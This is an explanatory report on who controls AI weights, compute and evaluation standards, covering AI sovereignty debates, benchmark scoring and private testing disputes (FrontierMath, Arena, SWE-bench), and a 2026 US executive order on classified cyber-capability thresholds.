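# Who sets evaluation standards for AI systems and who controls model weights and compute

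## What is being controlled, and what control means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a trained model, the computers that run it and the software around it. Different organisations usually train the model, own the computers and deploy the system in places such as hospitals or banks. Governments make laws about all of these activities, and testers measure how well the system performs. People who argue about who "controls" AI often mean different parts of the system, or different powers over the same part.

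### From training run to finished service

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, usually called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term this way.

Training sets the weights. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, starts with more or less random numbers and feeds in data, which for a language model is mostly text. The model predicts the next word, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Computers repeat this an enormous number of times. In a later stage called post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, for instance to follow instructions or refuse dangerous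 requests.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform in a training run. Engineers also quote operations per second, which measures speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^6 seconds, about twelve days, does 10^21 FLOP. In the wider sense, compute means processing capacity itself, including the chips and data centres that supply it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few organisations can do it.

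Training produces a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it after that, and its safeguards are easier to remove than a closed model's. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file, and outsiders send requests through an API, an interface that returns answers without handing over the weights. Whoever operates the API can log requests, refuse them, or stop answering.

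Few people use a model on its own. The deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, writes instructions for it, connects tools such as a search engine or a patient database, and decides who may use it. The weights, instructions, tools, safeguards, place of operation and users make up the deployed configuration. Two hospitals can run identical weights in configurations that behave quite differently. This matters most for general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many systems.

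A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and number of attempts a tester uses to run a model on the benchmark. Suppose a model solves a certain task three times in ten. If the harness allows five independent attempts and counts the best, the success rate is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, with no change to the weights or the task. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers judge every model's answers by the same criteria. But they may need to vary the prompts to measure what each model can do at its best. A threshold is the score, or the amount of compute, at which a rule begins to apply. Under Executive Order 14409 in the United States, for example, a covered frontier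 model is one that the government has found to meet a classified threshold of hacking ability.

### The organisations involved

*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes AI systems as the joint product of data providers, model developers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further for a special purpose) and deployers. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market. All of them depend on chip companies such as Nvidia, which design the processors, and on cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which own data centres and rent out the machines.

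States make law, buy AI and run testing institutes. Standards bodies write technical documents, which, in Yoo's account, serve mainly to settle which link in the chain handles which function. Many of these documents are not binding. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft that it hopes testers will adopt voluntarily. Third-party evaluators test models and are neither the developer nor a government.

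One organisation can fill several of these roles. Nvidia, for example, also offers cloud services and publishes its own open-weight models (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*).

### Four kinds of power

An organisation may have one or more of four powers over any part of a system. Rule-setting is the power to set general standards, such as which answers earn points on a benchmark, at what threshold a legal duty begins, or what makes a system "high-risk". Possession means holding the file or the machines in usable condition. Permission is the power to allow or forbid a particular use, which may come from a statute, a licence or a contract. Inspection is the power to examine the system by querying the model, reading its logs or studying the weights.

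The definition of possession mentions use because a file may sit on a cloud company's disks while only the customer has the key that decrypts it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft sells such an arrangement, in which customers keep the keys outside its cloud and can make their data unreadable to Microsoft. Microsoft then doesn't possess the data in any useful sense, although it possesses the disks. Weights are harder to protect this way because a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model, so the customer has to trust the hardware as well as the key.

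The power to set rules is easy to confuse with the power to grant permission because states often have both. A benchmark's author decides what counts as a correct answer but cannot forbid anything. The score starts to matter when a regulator or a buyer bases a decision on it.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort incoming patients by urgency. A developer abroad holds the weights, and the model runs on a cloud company's machines. The health ministry must approve the use, and it applies a test that a standards body wrote. An evaluator has a contractual right to examine the system twice a year. If the ministry withdraws its approval, the hospital may no longer use the model, even though the weights and machines are still there. The cloud company can switch off the machines, which stops the hospital from running the model even with the ministry's approval. The evaluator can report a serious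 fault but can't stop the hospital from using the model. If the developer replaces the weights, the ministry's approval applies only to the old model, which the hospital is no longer using.

### Formal authority and practical ability

Each of these powers can be a right, a capacity, or both. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority in firms, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, which the top executives may dominate. Those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

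In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent suggests one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The principal picks her own favourite if she is informed. Otherwise she accepts the agent's suggestion, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and their interests are partly aligned. The agent therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E)e, though he has no formal right to decide. If she is informed 20% of the time and he is informed 90% of the time, that probability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

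If the principal is a regulator and the agent is a developer, the regulator may have full legal power to refuse an AI model and still approve what the developer recommends, because only the developer has studied it. Inspection helps because it raises E. But in the principal-agent model, the principal can always reverse the agent's decision, and a state often can't. A government may know everything about an open-weight model, ban it, and still be unable to remove it from the hard drives of people who have already downloaded it.

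Political scientists make a similar distinction between what states have a right to do and what they are able to do. In *Stephen Krasner*, an essay on the sovereignty theorist, Keohane (2010) explains that Krasner defines authority as a mutually recognised right to engage in certain activities, whereas an actor can gain control by force or compulsion. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, applies this distinction to India, which in February 2026 required large platforms to run automated tools that catch unlawful material. Some months later the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements leading to child sexual abuse material. For Huynh the episode shows that the state's legal authority exceeds its control, since private companies build and operate the filters. That seems right about the filters, but the state did have some control over the company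 after the fact. Within a day it had ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and explain itself.

In the opposite case, a company has the ability to control a model but not the right. A cloud company can usually switch off a customer's model even if the contract forbids it, and pay damages later. Keohane observes that power without authority is costly and hard to sustain. In business, those costs are lawsuits and lost customers.

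Much of AI suppliers' practical power falls between these cases. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list ways a supplier can narrow a military customer's choices without commanding anyone. It can build refusals into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw service, or leave the customer unable to work out why the model suppressed an answer. Over time, customers also come to expect only what the product allows. Their argument is conceptual, illustrated mainly by a single dispute in which the Pentagon treated the developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It shows that suppliers can have this kind of leverage, but not how often they use it.

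A supplier's leverage depends largely on how hard it is to leave. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential public service may have to do to change cloud provider: rewrite applications for a different API, move large datasets, replace the identity and monitoring services, rebuild whatever it had fine-tuned, and retrain staff. A state can have undisputed jurisdiction over such a service but no workable way to change its provider without interrupting it.

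### What people mean by AI sovereignty

Governments tend to discuss these questions as questions of AI sovereignty. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The definition does not specify what control requires.

People often equate control with possession. In the dominant view, according to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), a country's sovereignty over AI grows with how much of the technology it has built for itself, owns and could build again. Only the United States and, less fully, China can meet that standard. The White House has promoted a version that other countries can buy. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign infrastructure, data, models and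 policies by adopting American technology while their own firms developed theirs. A buyer would possess the machines, but a model hosted at home may still need chips, software tools or updates from abroad, as Tran points out, and whoever sells those keeps some practical power over it.

Possessing compute can mean different things. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives three readings of "compute sovereignty": legal jurisdiction over the data centre, the nationality of the firm that owns it, and the nationality of the chip supplier. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips is Malaysian under the first reading and American under the other two.

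Other writers care more about who decides. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define sovereignty as a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure and its use, which is permission backed by practical ability. They argue that almost no country could own everything from minerals to applications, and recommend managing dependence through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. The institutes that published the paper list Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among their donors, and these firms gain if other countries keep buying. But the point about supply chains does not depend on who funds the research, since even the United States and China rely on foreign inputs.

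Wei and Shu's "decision sovereignty" requires a state to control which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models, which version runs, when the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. Control over logging is a form of inspection, and the rest is mostly permission. They do not require the state to possess the weights, provided that it owns the software that directs the models. Their position is weakest on versions, because if only the supplier has the weights, the state needs a contract to return to an earlier version, or a substitute ready to replace it.

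*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) combines possession and rule-setting in one index, a weighted sum of a country's capacity in data, compute, models and norms, each scored from 0 to 1. Tran objects to single scores because they hide differences between claims, and this index can do that. With equal weights, a country with 0.9 in data and norms and 0.1 in compute and models scores 0.5, and so does a country with those figures reversed, but the two would have very different problems if a foreign supplier withdrew. Singh and Sengupta built the index to help a government divide a budget, however, with weights that reflect its priorities, and a sum is less misleading for that purpose than for ranking countries.

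In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) sort the claims by Krasner's four senses of sovereignty. One is practical control over what crosses the border, such as data. Domestic sovereignty covers how public authority is organised and how effective it is, and Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outsiders out of a country's authority structures. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which in AI policy takes the form of alliances and coalitions. This recognition does not give a state model weights, compute or the right to inspect a model. Yew and colleagues also warn that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models and so get to define the word. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, in such offers, promise to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests that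 American law can reach those services.

Rule-setting gets the least attention in this literature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls it "definitional sovereignty", meaning control over the categories by which people judge data, machines and suppliers. A state can store its data at home, build its own data centres and still measure its progress on an index designed abroad. The paper also claims that procurement cannot supply this kind of sovereignty, which is only partly right. A government can commission a benchmark for far less than the cost of a data centre, but getting developers and buyers elsewhere to use it is harder.

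## Who writes benchmarks and decides how they are scored

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the decisions of the people who build and run the test. They choose which ability to measure, which tasks represent it, which harness to use, how to score each answer, how to combine the results, and when to correct or retire the benchmark. One organisation rarely makes all six decisions, and changing any one of them can substantially change a score.

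### Six decisions behind a score

University groups wrote many of the best-known benchmarks, so they largely decided what words like "reasoning" would mean in practice. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer wants to know whether a model calculates accurately enough for an application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking, and a test that suits one may not suit the other. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half had a contested definition of the ability they tested, or no definition.

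The choice of tasks can determine how models score on a benchmark. Suppose two models each solve half of a large pool of problems. If the tester keeps only the problems that the first solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second 0%. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models all failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so a sixth model of equal ability would score higher than the five.

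Whoever runs the test usually picks the harness. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, runs many models on FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. It can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. A developer that tests its own model can allow more. The benchmark's author normally sets the scoring rule. On FrontierMath, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing.

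Nonprofits such as Epoch AI and commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis combine results from many benchmarks into their own indexes. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also gives figures by subject. GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 points to 164. Because the overall lead was only two points, an index that gave more weight to software engineering could have put Anthropic first.

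Owners can also change a benchmark after people have begun to rely on it. In fall 2026, the company Arena redefined a score for how reliably models use the command line, so that a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, many models moved on that leaderboard, although the models had not changed. Benchmarks are retired more informally. An owner may stop updating one, or developers may stop reporting it once most models score near the top.

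A benchmark's reputation is a poor guide to its quality. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, including among those that developers and policymakers use widely. Most benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation.

### How a scoring rule reverses a ranking

Two hypothetical models take the same 100-question test and may decline to answer any question. Model A gets 60 right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40, for an average of 23.6 wrong answers. Model B gets 52 right and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 48, for an average of 1.9. The accuracies are invented, but the guessing rates match those Artificial Analysis measured in fall 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%).

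Let the score be the number right minus *k* times the number wrong.

| Penalty *k* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| 0.25 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 36.4 | 50.1 |

The models tie when 60 − 23.6*k* = 52 − 1.92*k*, which gives *k* ≈ 0.37. A leads when *k* is below that value, and B leads when it is above.

The right penalty *k* for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error would do. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, guessing always helps, while at *k* = 1 it helps only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A mathematician looking for ideas can check each suggestion and may not mind many bad ones, whereas a nurse asking about a dose would want *k* to be well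 above 1.

FrontierMath sets the penalty for a wrong answer, *k*, to 0, and Epoch tells the model this in its prompt. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can solve, but the best strategy is then to always submit an answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can recognize its own errors. Testers could publish how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer, so that each reader could choose a penalty.

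### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The public therefore writes the tasks and judges the answers, but the operators decide which models take part, how often each appears and when to remove it.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a number so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. On Arena's scale, which works like a chess rating, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes, and a model 17 points ahead only about 52%.

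*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of two million of these contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had been testing many unreleased versions at once under false names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see all its private scores and release only the version that did best.

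To measure how much this helped, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. They pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can enter several versions and keep the highest-scoring one benefits from noise.

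The operators have the better case on how much testing several versions raises the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of roughly 100 points for ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text. These figures are inconsistent, since more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the size of the gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen themselves, and estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The identical copies allow a rough check. Their margins of error were about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% margins, the best of twenty identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

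New votes gradually remove the effect of this luck, but a developer still benefits from testing versions that really differ and choosing the one that Arena's voters like most. LMArena calls this a service because it helps developers find their best model, but the public sees only the winner. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's reply missed this point, since the unpublished scores would have shown how well a company was doing across all its attempts.

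They also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models received 61.4% of it, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the platform's statistics. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", because the two open categories add up to 38.6%. They disagree more substantively about what the data can do. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena noted that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain among human voters.

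Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their frustration with how rarely their own model appeared. LMArena had its own reputation to protect. Neither side's interest shows who is right, and both sides agree on the most important facts, which are that private testing took place and that developers did not have to publish the results.

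A separate episode had already embarrassed the operators that April, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human judges but released a different model to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta "should have made it clearer".

LMArena's operators have changed some rules since then. Under their May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score stayed "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in (LMArena, 2025). The operators also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had, without announcement, almost stopped appearing in the contests, though the official list had only 47. By April 2026 the platform was called Arena, and a developer that wanted a score listed before general release had to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical,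 according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

In 2025 Arena's operators promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction" of the platform's data, which may or may not include every vote. Under the rules in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several model versions anonymously and get the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time, and for publication of every score.

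Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026), and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The developers on its leaderboard are obvious customers for that service, so Arena has a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect the credibility it sells.

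### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch hired mathematicians to write them. Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems and can see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

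Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

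OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rivals solved about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two innocent explanations for the gap: OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and the set of problems had changed in the meantime. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from these causes or from cheating, a doubt that keeping a benchmark secret is supposed to prevent.

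Withholding the solutions to 50 problems helps only partly, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that OpenAI would still own and see the questions in this set. He wanted a test on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance.

Epoch has since promised to disclose funding and access from the start of each project. Its description of FrontierMath now states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released that June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of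 problems* reports that scores went up while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

So FrontierMath scores were mostly a reliable guide to which model was best at mathematics, but they understated how much research mathematics AI could do. A rule with a fixed threshold depends on how high a model scores, so errors like these could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Developers' own runs of SWE-bench

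SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, measures how well models fix real problems in open-source software, using automated tests to check whether each fix works. Few people dispute this kind of rule, but developers usually run the benchmark on their own models with their own harnesses.

Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much the harness can affect a score. The model scored 63.7% with a simple harness and 70.3% on the same 489 tasks with a more elaborate one. The second harness generated several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke existing tests and used another model to choose among the rest. Anthropic explained this, but charts that compare companies often have room for only one number per model.

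Developers can also tailor training to a benchmark. Branford and Kraft report a common suspicion that companies score highly on SWE-bench by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test. This is harder to detect than copying the test itself, and it is not clearly cheating, since a company that wants a model to fix software has good reason to train it on software problems. But a rise in the score may overstate the model's improvement on other code.

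In 2024 OpenAI helped select the 500 checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which became the version of SWE-bench that most developers reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score because many of the remaining tests were faulty and models appeared to have seen solutions during training. OpenAI doesn't own SWE-bench, but when a leading developer stops reporting a score, readers lose a comparison they had come to expect.

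### Does control of a benchmark bring control of the story?

Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that control over benchmarks creates "epistemic power over the narrative of AI progress", meaning that whoever controls the benchmark controls the account of progress. This holds only if people learn about progress mainly from benchmarks, the controller's decisions significantly affect what they learn, outsiders cannot check those decisions, and no rival account interferes.

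People rely heavily on benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang observe that a claim to "state-of-the-art" performance is almost always a claim about a benchmark, and that companies repeat such scores in press releases and regulatory filings. Other evidence about AI does not come from benchmark owners. For example, Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. This figure measures use, and the increase may simply mean that authors became more willing to admit it.

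The cases above show that a scoring rule can put either of two models first, and that a better harness raised Claude's score by more than six points. Correcting FrontierMath, however, hardly changed the ranking, even though two-fifths of its problems had mistakes. Control over a benchmark therefore seems to give more power over how advanced AI looks than over which of several very different models looks best.

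The claim is weakest on whether outsiders can check results. OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath, yet Epoch could test o3 and publish a much lower score because the contract allowed it. Arena's operators did not publish the private tests, but outsiders found them by collecting contests from the site. In both cases the correction came months after the practice began, and o3 had already made headlines. Wohnig and colleagues add that the curator of a fully private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring. To check such a curator, outsiders need some right to examine the model or the test, and few have one.

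Rival benchmarks reduce the power of any one benchmark's owner, but they also give developers more scores to choose from. If two equally good models take ten unrelated tests, and each has an even chance of leading on each test, a given model will lead on at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. Its developer can truthfully advertise that result. Rival benchmarks protect readers only if somebody reports all the scores together, and whoever does so gains some of the power that the benchmark owners lost.

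Users can run their own tests. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers, users and regulators evaluate models for different purposes. A bank that tries three models on its own paperwork has little reason to care which model leads in Arena. These tests protect the bank well, but it will seldom publish the results, so they do little to change what others believe about the models.

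Benchmarks also lose validity quickly. Esposito and Zhang model a score as *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias such as leaked questions, *ε* is random error and *B* is the benchmark's validity. If *B* halves, the variance of the random part quadruples. Questions distinguish best between good models when they are close to the limit of what the leading models can do, so *B* falls as models improve, unless someone pays for harder questions.

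This suggests that owners of a single benchmark will not keep their power for long. Esposito and Zhang think it will pass to whoever can afford to replace the benchmark, because harder questions need rarer experts and cost more and more. They also expect private producers to spend too little, since a good benchmark benefits many people who never pay for it. The second argument is standard economics and probably right. They assume the rising cost in their model and support that assumption with pay data from micro1, a platform that recruits such experts.

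In mathematics, at least, the cost may not rise that way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch builds its newer benchmarks from problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and that one of these benchmarks includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nobody has to invent a question harder than the last one or know its answer. In September 2026 Epoch added a set of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. This approach won't work for medical advice or legal drafting, where someone still has to judge what a good answer is. Control over the benchmark is likely to last longer in those fields.

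A benchmark's owner can shape how people first judge a new model, especially with a private test in a field where answers are hard to check. That influence usually fades as others run their own tests. The owner's decisions last longer when a government or a large buyer writes the score into its rules.

### Who should write which test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a University of Oxford memo, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider four arrangements for writing tests. A government's AI safety institute can write a test itself, write it with contractors, or pay outside groups to write it independently. In the fourth arrangement, AI companies write their own tests. Companies may also fund outside groups. The memo says there are nine criteria for choosing which arrangement suits a given test, but its numbered list has eight.

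| Criterion | Question to ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | How rare is the expertise, for example in virology? | Choose an author that has the experts or can hire them |
| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified data? | If so, a public body should usually do it |
| Urgency | Could harm come soon, with no adequate test available? | Choose whoever can finish first |
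| Incentives | How much does it matter to prevent this harm, and does the author gain from a good result? | The graver the harm, the larger the public role |
| Access to the model | Must the author adjust the model or study its inner workings? | Choose the developer, or outsiders to whom it gives access |
| Cost | How much data, expert time and compute does the test need? | The author needs enough money |
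| Technical skill | Does the method need special experience with AI systems? | Companies and specialised evaluators have an advantage |
| Verifiability | Could a public body tell if the test did not work? | If so, it can rely more on private authors |

In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to write a test, and then which of those groups should. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons requires rare skills, possibly classified data and extensive access to the model, so they would have public bodies write the test in-house. Studying whether a model helps novices with information that is already public doesn't require such secrecy, so they would fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

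Thurnherr and colleagues focus on dangerous capabilities, but their criteria also help to explain what went wrong with FrontierMath. The partnership made sense on cost and expertise, because OpenAI had money and technical skill and Epoch could recruit the mathematicians. It did badly on incentives, because OpenAI stood to gain from a high score, and on verifiability, because almost nobody outside could read the problems. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their memo is not a detailed procedure. They don't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other, so someone still has to decide whether a biased expert is better than an independent amateur.

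They are also wary of outside evaluators that depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, and suggest that public bodies could accredit these evaluators or negotiate access for them. Arena's growth makes this worry more pressing now than when they wrote.

### Regions and professions without tests of their own

Most of the world takes little part in any of these decisions. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), who found that mainly elite Western institutions had written the popular ones. Several contained too many questions about men and Western places, so a model can score well on them and still know little about a country such as Peru.

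*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) argues that Latin America is harmed by its lack of local benchmarks. Public institutions can't test products on local tasks, so they have to believe what foreign suppliers tell them. Local companies can't improve foreign models either, because the software that searches for better prompts and workflows needs a score to optimise. The paper gives the example of a system that has learned to recognise crop pests from European and North American photographs. On a Colombian coffee farm, it would still return plausible names, and without a local test nobody would notice that they were wrong.

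They blame the shortage mainly on how few people have all the skills needed. A benchmark for Mexican health records needs a doctor who knows the correct answers, an engineer who can turn them into a scoring program, a statistician who can draw a representative sample and a developer who can make the test run reliably. Doctors, lawyers and agronomists are therefore shut out of writing benchmarks in their own fields, in rich countries too, and engineers decide what counts as correct.

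The argument is plausible, but the examples only illustrate it, and Daniel and colleagues don't measure how badly foreign models do in the region. They also have their own platform to promote, LatamBoard, where they invite universities, public bodies and companies to publish tests. They want each benchmark to be open, so that public institutions can use it to check products and companies can use it to improve them. But once a company has tuned its product to a public test, a ministry can no longer learn much from a high score on that test about how the product will do on other cases. Daniel and colleagues only partly address this problem.

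One remedy is to publish some of the questions for companies to practise on and keep the rest for the ministry. Wohnig and colleagues propose a version of this for AI testing in general, in which questions stay secret until the test runs and the organisers retire and publish some after each round. A region would then need people paid to write new questions every year.

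## When a government sets the test

A government that tests AI models can measure what a model does, set a threshold, and attach a consequence to crossing it. In drink-driving law, a breathalyser takes the measurement, legislators choose the limit, and drivers above the limit lose their licences. Anyone with access to a model can measure it, as Epoch AI and Arena do. A company or charity can also announce a threshold, but only a public authority can impose one on developers who never agreed to it and penalise those who ignore it.

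A threshold means little unless someone also specifies the test harness, because an official who controls the harness can change which models a rule covers without changing the threshold. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model has a 45% chance of solving each one. With one attempt at each task, it has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 by luck. If the tester allows two independent attempts at each task, the model will solve about 70 on average (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70), and the rule will almost certainly cover it.

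### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a test and a procedure around it. The order assigned the work to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence.

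Section 3(a) first requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process does not cover other capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

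The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The grammar suggests that this phrase refers to the threshold, but in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to cover both the threshold and the decision on each model. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes it as the power to decide when to share assessments. Section 3(b) leaves the decision on individual models to "the Federal Government" without naming an office, so Liu's reading is plausible but not certain.

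Section 3(b) also describes voluntary steps for developers. They can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public may have to wait longer. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

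The order doesn't define "trusted partner," but Section 2 suggests who might benefit. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

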